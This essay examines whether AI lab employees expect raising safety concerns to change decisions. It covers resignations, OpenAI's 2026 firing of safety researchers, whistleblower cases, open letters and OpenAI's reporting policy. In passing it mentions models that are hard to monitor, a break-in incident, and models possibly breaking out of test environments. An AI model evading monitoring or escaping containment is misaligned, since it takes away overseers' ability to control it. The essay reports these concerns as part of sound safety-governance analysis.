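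Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) gave his estimate as under 10%, but Nolan quoted him as writing "greater than 10 percent". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He soon clarified that, according to Anthropic's risk report, present models had little chance of gaining such power.

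Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, also responded, in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

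If Marks is right about senior staff, management already knew most of what Coxon could have told it. In the decision rule, p is tiny when the listener already agrees but still won't act. The engineer with the flawed test is in a different situation, because a manager may not know about the cut-off answers. Coxon's resignation makes more sense as a message to people outside the company. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that it caught the attention of lawmakers and other figures outside the field.

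Belief in the danger can't by itself explain why Coxon left, because Hubinger and Marks hold much the same belief and stayed. They may have stayed because they could reasonably expect to change more from inside than Coxon could, since each runs a team and Gold and colleagues described Coxon as relatively junior. They may also accept the argument, which Coxon rejected, that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front. That would give them more reason to stay even if they had no more influence than Coxon. The published exchange does not show which of these reasons mattered.

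Anthropic answered that it had always been open about the technology's "unprecedented risks" and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with a departing critic about a month before the company's reported target date for its initial public offering. Their willingness to do so is some evidence of psychological safety at Anthropic, at least for team leaders. An engineer who doesn't lead a team might not feel able to do the same. Their replies also show why exit and voice should not be treated as opposites here, since the most specific criticism of Anthropic's plans came from somebody who stayed.

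### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to audit the incident independently.

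OpenAI said that day that the three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). A week later it called this a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has not said what information was involved.

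On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each also posted an account on X.

| Employee | Reason the company gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared company intellectual property |
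| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. All three denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. According to Korbak and colleagues, the article had damaged their efforts to get several companies to limit models that nobody can monitor. They also wrote that a rumour was circulating about a shared board-level memo, and that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

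Their public statements give some support to their view. In September, Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang had warned about the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Less than three weeks before his job at OpenAI ended, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

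But 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition for slower development, so if public criticism were enough to cost someone a job there, one would expect far more than three dismissals. Korbak and Balesni stood out for their close contact with outside groups, which could give them both unusual influence and unusual opportunities to break confidentiality rules. Wang's case doesn't fit either side's account neatly, since the reason she says she was given had nothing to do with outside evaluators, and she acknowledges opening the email.

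Both sides may be describing the same conduct. The letter says that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies along the way. A researcher could have followed the working practices of August and still have broken a rule as the company's lawyers interpreted it in late September. In that case, the dispute would be about what the rules allowed. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

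Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and left the company in July, took a position between the two. He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he argued that whether such a damaging step was justified depended greatly on the kind of information involved, and that the company had not explained enough. Employers often withhold such details for legal reasons, so OpenAI's limited explanation is not evidence of a pretext, but it leaves outsiders and most of the staff unable to check the company's reasons.

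In February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, according to a summary by KFGO. The company said that she had discriminated against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false". As in Aschenbrenner's case, OpenAI cited the conduct of an employee who had raised concerns.

### Did colleagues go quiet?

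Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former coworkers "afraid to speak". Wang told those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". These claims are serious and come from people who know the staff well, but they are second-hand, and the people making them were in a dispute with the company and had a reason to emphasise the harm.

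Nobody has published independent evidence that staff raised fewer concerns afterwards. Forlini reported continuing controversy among OpenAI's employees, which shows that at least some of them were still willing to discuss the matter. But frightened people seldom tell reporters they are frightened, so the fact that no current employees have confirmed the letter is weak evidence against it. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", but such a promise helps only people who believe it.

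A reasonable colleague might become more cautious even if every dismissal was justified. Suppose she initially saw a 20% chance that OpenAI punishes outspoken staff, and thinks dismissals like these are twice as likely at a company that does. Her estimate should rise to about 33%. She could reach that figure without believing the three, as long as she didn't know whether their dismissals were justified. If the company gave her convincing evidence that they were, her estimate could return to 20% or fall below it.

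That would be a change in c, the expected cost of speaking up, and would count as fear. The dismissals could also have lowered p for some concerns, because Korbak had been the link to an outside auditor whose findings managers could not easily ignore. The three worried that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, NPR reported.

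### Insiders who got results

AIWI has published 22 cases, chosen from more than 70 it reviewed. Six concern named people, including Gebru and Kokotajlo. AIWI found that all six tried internal channels before taking the matter outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. An engineer who read only this might conclude that persistence always leads to change.

The other four named cases come from the wider tech industry. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned, and his campaign helped end the project. Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook documents and later testified, which influenced laws in the EU and the UK. Shane Jones raised concerns about violent and sexual images from a Microsoft image generator. The company updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. Lukasz Krupski reported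 safety problems at Tesla and won two legal cases, but received only about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

"Some change" covers everything from the end of a project to a software update. An employee estimating p cares about the chance of getting the change she wants. If she wanted a product taken off the market, an update to it may feel like a defeat. AIWI also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. It acknowledges that the link between Kokotajlo's case and later whistleblower laws is unknown.

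Selection could account for both of AIWI's findings. Suppose employees raise 1,000 concerns inside their companies in a year, and managers fix 300 of them immediately. Of the other 700, employees drop 660 and take 40 outside. Eight of those 40 lead to a visible change, and the press remembers those eight best. In a collection of six cases drawn from the eight, everyone would have tried inside first and everyone would have gotten results. Yet only 30% of the concerns raised inside and 20% of those taken outside would have succeeded, and the collection would omit the 660 dropped concerns, which matter most for studying futility.

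It is still a little surprising that all six raised their concerns internally first, since only half of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers did. If the true rate for AIWI's cases were also half, the chance of all six doing so would be one in 64. Technology workers may be more willing to go to their managers first, or AIWI may count a request for clarification, such as Poulson's, as an internal attempt when Beri and Baker would not.

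AIWI's other 16 cases are anonymous disclosures to journalists, mostly from the year to February 2026, and some are closer to the engineer's problem. In April 2025, OpenAI insiders said the company had cut safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models rather than the ones it released. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about child sexual abuse material, and nobody acted on them. AIWI judged that in all 16 cases internal channels were missing, inadequate, or part of the complaint.

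People who go to the press anonymously presumably still think that speaking up can work somewhere. Anonymity makes a disclosure less risky but no more convincing, so their choice suggests that they fear their employer and expect little from managers. The fear has some basis. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to find out who had access to the leaked information.

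AIWI also concludes that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces named disclosure. The comparison is not quite fair, because the named cases took years to develop, some of them most of a decade. Some of the people who spoke anonymously in 2025 may still identify themselves.

### Other reasons for leaving

Sceptics' first explanation for such resignations is money. ifanr reported that when Robinson's essay appeared, one reader joked that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. Some readers demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how much equity they hold and have sold.

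Wealth makes it easier to resign and to criticise the company afterwards, but it doesn't explain why one rich researcher leaves while an equally rich colleague stays. It can also give people a reason to stay. In November 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and Platformer pointed out that their equity stood to be worth millions if he ran the company. Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk, so money can't have been his motive. A proper test of the sceptics' view would compare people who left with colleagues of similar wealth who stayed.

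Other job offers matter more for interpreting perceived efficacy. According to Fortune (2024), Leike and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. None of them gave up on making AI safer. An engineer may well leave if she thinks she has a 20% chance of making her lab's models safer by staying and a 40% chance of doing something as valuable at a rival. Her resignation shows only that she expected to achieve more elsewhere, not that she thought her efforts at the lab were futile. Coxon's moves are harder to interpret this way, because he had already left OpenAI for Anthropic before he concluded that neither was acting responsibly.

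Disagreement about strategy overlaps with low perceived efficacy but is distinct from it. Hitzig could have had a full hearing on advertising and still resigned when the company went ahead. Once a business decision is settled, p may be close to zero for everyone, even people management respects. Leike also disagreed about priorities, and Coxon objected to the race itself. People who leave for such reasons might readily have reported a broken test a week before they left.

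The largest gap in the evidence concerns the people who stayed. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in a matter of months, according to Fortune. A few unusual temperaments can't easily explain so many departures from one group, though Kokotajlo acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Some of those who stayed may have had concerns that managers acted on, and others may have been waiting for shares to vest or have given up, but outsiders can't tell which.

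When employees raise a concern and get a result, it rarely makes the news, because nobody has a reason to call a journalist when a manager agrees to rerun a test. One exception is *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which appeared the day after the October dismissals became public and drew on internal Slack messages to describe a dispute that staff won. A victory over the company's president is no more typical than a public resignation, and it does not show how often staff prevail on safety. But the dispute gave employees who followed it a recent example of managers giving way, at the company that five of the eight people in the table had left.

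## What do open letters by lab employees show?

Large numbers of lab employees have signed open letters about company policy and the pace of AI development, which one person can do very little to change. The letters are good evidence that staff will speak up together, but weaker evidence that doing so works. After two of the five best-known letters, the signers quickly got most of what they wanted, but one of those two letters was not a safety complaint. None of the five was about a specific fault in a test or safeguard.

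### What a letter adds to one person's warning

Managers find it harder to ignore a group than one engineer, so employees who sign together are more likely to have an effect. Signing together also tends to lower each person's risk, because a company that would fire one critic may be unable to do without forty. If it punished only one signer, it would probably pick the organiser.

A letter can also create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose all ten members of a testing team privately think the length limit spoils the capability test, but each assumes the others are happy with it. A confidential survey that only their manager reads wouldn't correct that assumption, but if all ten signed a memo, each would see that the other nine agree and that everyone on the team knows this. Any of them could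 then raise the problem in the launch meeting and expect support.

Some signers and organisers have said that they want open letters to create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beneath *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Earlier that year, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about military AI that accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the two companies. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers argued that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

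People can have common knowledge of a worry without collective efficacy, the shared belief that acting together will bring about a result. All ten members of the team might know that everyone distrusts the test, yet agree that management will launch even if they object together.

Collective efficacy also does not give each signer a high p. A letter with forty names might have a 30% chance of success, even though the fortieth name adds almost nothing to that chance. The fortieth person may sign anyway because she gives up little by signing, because she feels she ought to, or because her name might lead others to sign.

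### Waiting for others to sign

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits to her of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose two ten-person teams each consider a letter asking for a rerun of the capability test.

| Team | Signatures each member needs to see first | Final number of signatures |
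|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In the first team, one person signs unprompted, a second signs after seeing one signature, a third after seeing two, and so on. In the second team, the second person is slightly more cautious and wants to see two signatures, so nobody follows the first. A manager comparing the two letters would think the first team was far more worried, although the teams are almost identical.

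Early signatures can therefore matter much more than late ones. If a letter with one name has a 5% chance of getting the rerun and a letter with ten names has a 40% chance, the second person to sign in the first team raises the chance by 35 percentage points, because eight colleagues sign after her. The tenth person to sign raises it very little, though also at very little risk.

An organiser could get all ten members of the second team to sign by asking each of them privately how many colleagues they would need beside them, and publishing the letter only once enough people had promised to sign. Each would then have nine others for company. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures by the end of its first day, so its organisers had probably collected many in advance. The military letter gained signatures publicly, going from just over 200 on a Thursday afternoon, according to Axios' *Google,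 OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, to more than 450 when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared soon afterwards. Seeing the early names may have encouraged others to sign, or more people may just have heard about the letter.

### Five letters

| Letter | Demand | Signatories | Share of staff | Anonymity | Management's stance | What followed |
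|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2018 | Google should cancel a drone-footage project and never build warfare technology | 3,000–4,000 | About 4–6% | Staff circulated it inside Google | Resisted at first | Google let the contract expire and published AI principles |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should reinstate Sam Altman and resign | More than 700 | Over 90% | Senior staff signed by name | Executives signed, against the board | Altman returned and most of the board left |
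| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI companies should adopt four principles on raising concerns | 13, including 8 former employees | Under 1% | 6 of 13 | OpenAI was already loosening its exit terms | California later protected some AI whistleblowers |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse two military uses of AI | Nearly 1,000 | Under 0.5% | About half | Altman promised the same limits | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
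| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government should support tools for pacing AI development | 1,324 by early August | 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI | 24% on the first day | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Company leaders backed pacing, and the White House did not |

The shares are rough and depend on who counts as staff. Andrew Trask divided the July statement's signatures by headcounts from LinkedIn, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask's figure for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, was 1.9%. But he counted every signer from Google, and akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes people from other parts of the company, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. The signers would be about 0.1% of all staff at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

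A low share of signers may understate how many employees agreed. Trask counted on the first evening, when many employees may not have seen the statement. Others may have thought one more name would make no difference.

### Bargaining power in 2018 and 2023

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google employees leaked information about it to journalists before they signed a protest letter, and the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes what followed as the joint work of employees and the media. IT-Online printed the letter in *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018). The signers asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". According to Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), 3,000 people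 signed in April 2018. Alphabet had about 70,000 employees at the time, according to Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*.

In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. Of the three letters about how companies develop or use AI, this one has the strongest evidence of success, because Google soon did much of what the signers asked. The press and colleagues who resigned also helped. In *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) wrote only that the objections "contributed" to the decision.

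Google also gave up little money, as the contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Other companies took over the work, so the signers changed what Google did without ending the programme. Google's AI principles included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but Google removed it in February 2025. In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but this is harder to credit to the letter because JEDI was a separate project.

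Even in 2018, some organisers doubted that letters were enough. After staff learned that Google was building a censored search engine for China, two anonymous employees circulating a new protest letter called this way of working "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They could reasonably expect to win one dispute but have little influence over the next decision. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day walkout over sexual harassment. Belfield says the walkout helped to end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff.

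The November 2023 letter by OpenAI's staff most clearly shows employees' bargaining power. Three days after the board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. OpenAI and Altman agreed on his return within two days of the letter's publication. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for it, but the employees' threat was probably decisive, because the board would have had little left to govern if nearly all the staff had quit.

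The letter calling for Altman's return had advantages that a safety letter would rarely have. Its signers had a financial interest in his return, and executives signed too, so employees were defying the board but not their own managers. Once nine in ten colleagues had signed, some of the last signers may have joined mainly to avoid standing out. Staff at a lab can evidently reverse a major decision in days, but that does not mean they would take the same risk to delay a model.

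*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites Belfield's view that AI workers have been able to organise because they share a coherent culture and companies compete for scarce talent. Scarcity gives a letter force only if the signers might stop work or leave. The employees who signed the 2023 letter said they would leave, and they had other jobs to go to.

### Why Google did not give way again

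By 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their leaders to "continue to refuse" permission for the same uses. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company. They verified each signer's employment but let people withhold their names from the public, and about half did.

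Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to a memo that Engadget described. The letter may have encouraged him to say so. But the word "continue" in the letter shows that the signers thought the companies were already refusing, so Altman could equally have been stating a position he already held.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. Altman later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). The signers can claim some credit for that promise, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT and a senior employee had resigned. To Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee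 against certain kinds of domestic surveillance.

Bullock found no such guarantee in the deal that Google signed in April. One day earlier, more than 580 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, had sent Pichai a separate letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. The contract stated that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google could not monitor what the Pentagon did on classified networks.

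Comparing the two Google protests shows how much a letter depends on its circumstances.

| | 2018 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Alphabet's staff who signed | About 4–6% | About 0.3% at first |
| Stage of the deal | The work had already begun | The deal was about to be signed |
| What rivals had done | Less relevant to Google's decision | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| Risk of refusing | Loss of a small contract | Possible penalties like those imposed on Anthropic |

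The government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused, so Google had more to fear than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave the reporter two further explanations: layoffs had weakened employees' position, and Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the letter. Employees who have no shared place to talk can all object to a contract and never learn how many others do.

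The same researcher wanted to "use the little leverage that exists" to make Google's leaders more open about such deals. People therefore sign letters even when their collective efficacy is low, perhaps hoping for a smaller concession than they ask for.

Google did abandon one military project that year. On 11 February it told the Pentagon that it was leaving a $100 million contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. The February letter appeared about two weeks later, so it can't have caused the withdrawal. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed linked the decision to an internal ethics review. If that review led to the withdrawal, an internal process achieved what the open letters did not, but Google's official explanation gave staff no reason to have more confidence in that process.

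Some employees also made their request less publicly. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 people who worked on AI at Google wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. He had expressed support for Anthropic's position before the letter, so the letter probably didn't change his mind.

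### Doubting the company, or doubting that it can act alone

The signers of *A Right to Warn* plainly distrusted internal channels. They wrote that employees could voice concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
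- They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They should support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first and last principles mainly reduce c, what an employee expects to lose by speaking up. The second could also raise p, because a concern would reach people who do not answer to the manager responsible for the problem. William Saunders, one of the signers, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that employees should not have to trust the company to handle concerns properly by itself.

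The list of names shows fear just as clearly. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, and the only current employee of any lab to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Platformer criticised the group for offering few details of the recklessness it alleged. The signers said confidentiality agreements limited what they could say, but readers still had little basis for judging the allegation.

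The letter had less influence on later events than their order suggests. OpenAI had already dropped its harshest terms for departing employees the month before the letter. California's SB 53 became law more than a year after it and protects only some of the people the signers wanted to protect. The signers may have helped to get lawmakers to consider whistleblower protections, but many others were campaigning for them too.

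*Pacing the Frontier* is instead addressed to the U.S. government. Its signers made a single request, that the government "support an international effort" to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, although people often describe it as a call for slower development. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

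Most of the published reasons for appealing to government concern the limits of what one company or country can do alone. The statement refers to competitive pressure on each of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and a colleague who posts as viemccoy praised the statement for asking the government to do something labs could not do by themselves. An employee could believe this and still have complete confidence in her chief executive, so the appeal does not necessarily mean that employees have given up on their managers.

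Some signers may have doubted both. They did not have to say whether they had raised the matter internally or what response they expected, and someone who thinks her managers would race ahead even under an international agreement could sign the statement as readily as someone who trusts them. The statement is therefore poor evidence that employees think raising concerns inside the labs is futile, and it has no bearing on whether they would report a broken test.

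### When the chief executive signs too

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's cofounders signed the July statement. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer also signed, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Signing can still count as voice under the definition used here, because the employees were reporting a problem to a government that could act on it, and nobody has reported that they had to sign. But the statement provides little evidence about whether they would contradict their managers. An Anthropic engineer who saw Amodei's name above hers took almost no risk with her employer and told it nothing new. Signers at Google and Meta may have risked more, since Mowshowitz named only Anthropic and OpenAI as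 endorsing the statement.

Anonymity was less common when management was more supportive. Almost half of the signers of *A Right to Warn* withheld their names, as did about half of those who signed the February letter and a third of those who wrote to Pichai in April. In July, 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) did so. The letters differed in too many other ways to show that management's support explains the difference. It is still surprising that so many people in July hid their names on a statement that the heads of their own companies might have signed, though some may have been avoiding public attention rather than their employers.

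Personal comments are better evidence that employees are speaking independently. In its endorsement, OpenAI said that the world might need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, went well beyond that position when he wrote under his own name that people might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "in the near future", or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

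Management's involvement probably increased the number of signatures and weakened the message. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, criticized the statement for "softpedaling". He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of test environments or future ones replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and worthwhile, because fewer people would have signed a stronger statement.

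The ambiguity also limits the common knowledge the statement could create. A signer learned that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many thought they would need it within a year or how many feared extinction. Similarly, if the ten members of the testing team signed a memo saying only that "tests should be reliable", each would still be unsure whether the others objected to the length limit.

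### After the July statement

By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In September, Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training "partly in response" to the concerns behind it. It is hard to give the signers much credit, because Altman had already said by the end of July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause. On 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

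Anthropic had already called for a global mechanism for pausing AI development on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement, so the statement did not win the company over to coordinated pacing either. The signers more plausibly spread the idea and its vocabulary. In September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", but explained that this meant progress "slower than it otherwise could be", not stopping. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects these responses along with those from Washington.

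The signers had asked only the government to act, and it was hostile. Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vice President JD Vance said companies building Frankenstein should stop instead of asking for regulation. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead and pace the frontier" without waiting for anyone's permission, and warned that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. Management's support had helped make the July statement hard to ignore, but it also made the cause easier to dismiss as corporate lobbying.

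By mid-September, an employee who had signed because she thought only governments could coordinate a slowdown had reason to expect less from them. But she had gained an argument to use inside her own company. Amodei had written that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them", so an Anthropic engineer could now quote him when asking for ten more days to rerun a test.

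## Do internal reporting policies give staff reason to expect a response?

Reporting policies at AI labs give staff some reason to expect someone will read a safety concern, but much less reason to expect it will change a decision. OpenAI sets deadlines for answering reports of misconduct but not for answering safety concerns, and no lab regularly publishes the outcomes of staff reports. Laws in California and the EU entitle some people who report concerns to hear what the company did in response, but often too late to affect a launch that is a week away.

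Much of a typical reporting policy deals with retaliation, which affects c, what staff expect to lose by speaking up. Six other features bear more directly on p, how much speaking up raises the chance of change: who receives a report, whether that person can stop a launch, how soon the company has to answer, what it tells the reporter, whether staff can take a concern past management, and whether the company publishes outcomes. A policy could ban all retaliation without addressing any of these features.

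### OpenAI's deadlines leave out safety concerns

OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish its reporting policy, in October 2024, and replaced the three-page document with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the new version as the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the old policy and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations.

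OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, which mostly means breaking the law or a company rule, from AI safety concerns. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The engineer with the flawed capability test has a safety concern, and OpenAI promises less in response to it than to a report of misconduct.

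| | Report of misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring special circumstances | No deadline |
| What OpenAI examines | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
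| What the reporter hears | The outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow | That the review has ended, and outcomes "to the extent appropriate" |

AIWI credits OpenAI with these deadlines without mentioning that they apply only to misconduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, does the same in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Under this distinction, equally dangerous problems can be treated differently. An intentional breach of OpenAI's testing rules counts as misconduct, so if somebody had set the length limit to make the model look safe, OpenAI would aim to acknowledge the engineer's report within two business days. If the limit was an honest mistake, no deadline would apply.

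OpenAI says staff should usually raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because people often need a lot of context to judge them. That is sensible advice for the engineer, whose launch is a week away. A colleague who knows the test could check her finding in an afternoon, while even the 30-day deadline for misconduct reports would come far too late. The formal route is for people who have tried the ordinary one, don't know how to use it or don't feel able to. They can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service through which Compliance can also reply.

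Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. This suits a warning that never reached senior leaders, as in the dispute over Challenger's O-rings. If the leaders approving the launch don't know about the cut-off answers, a review should correct that. If they know and have decided to go ahead, Compliance can conclude that the proper people made the decision and close the matter, even if the decision was wrong.

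How much such a review can achieve therefore depends on why concerns fail. Suppose staff raise 100 concerns that change nothing, because decision-makers never hear 30 of them and reject the other 70. A perfect review of this kind would get the 30 heard, and decision-makers would then reject some of those on their merits.

The Compliance team may refer a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to AIWI, the policy gives employees no direct path to that committee and no right of appeal. The policy also doesn't delay a launch during a review. The Safety Advisory Group has the expertise to understand the engineer's finding, but OpenAI's leaders can override the group, so the launch could go ahead even if she convinced it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove this power.

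OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith, with sound reasoning and after real debate. If they did, OpenAI tells staff, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Some employees will read this as a hint to keep quiet. It is also candid, because someone who thinks the whole company is moving too fast should not expect a compliance team to slow it down.

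### What OpenAI told the index

Some of OpenAI's answers to a Future of Life Institute survey on reporting policies sound stronger than its policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said that the people who handle reports can open investigations on their own authority, even into senior managers, and hire outside experts without approval. But under OpenAI's policy, the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, so the power to investigate independently may not help an engineer who raises one.

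Another survey question was whether the policy protects staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or campaign groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI answered "Full" and added a note that mentions only government agencies. Its policy protects staff who report to authorities, even if they haven't told the company first. It has no general protection for talking to the press, and according to its EU appendix, the law there protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. An employee who relied on the survey answer and took the test logs to a newspaper could be making a serious mistake.

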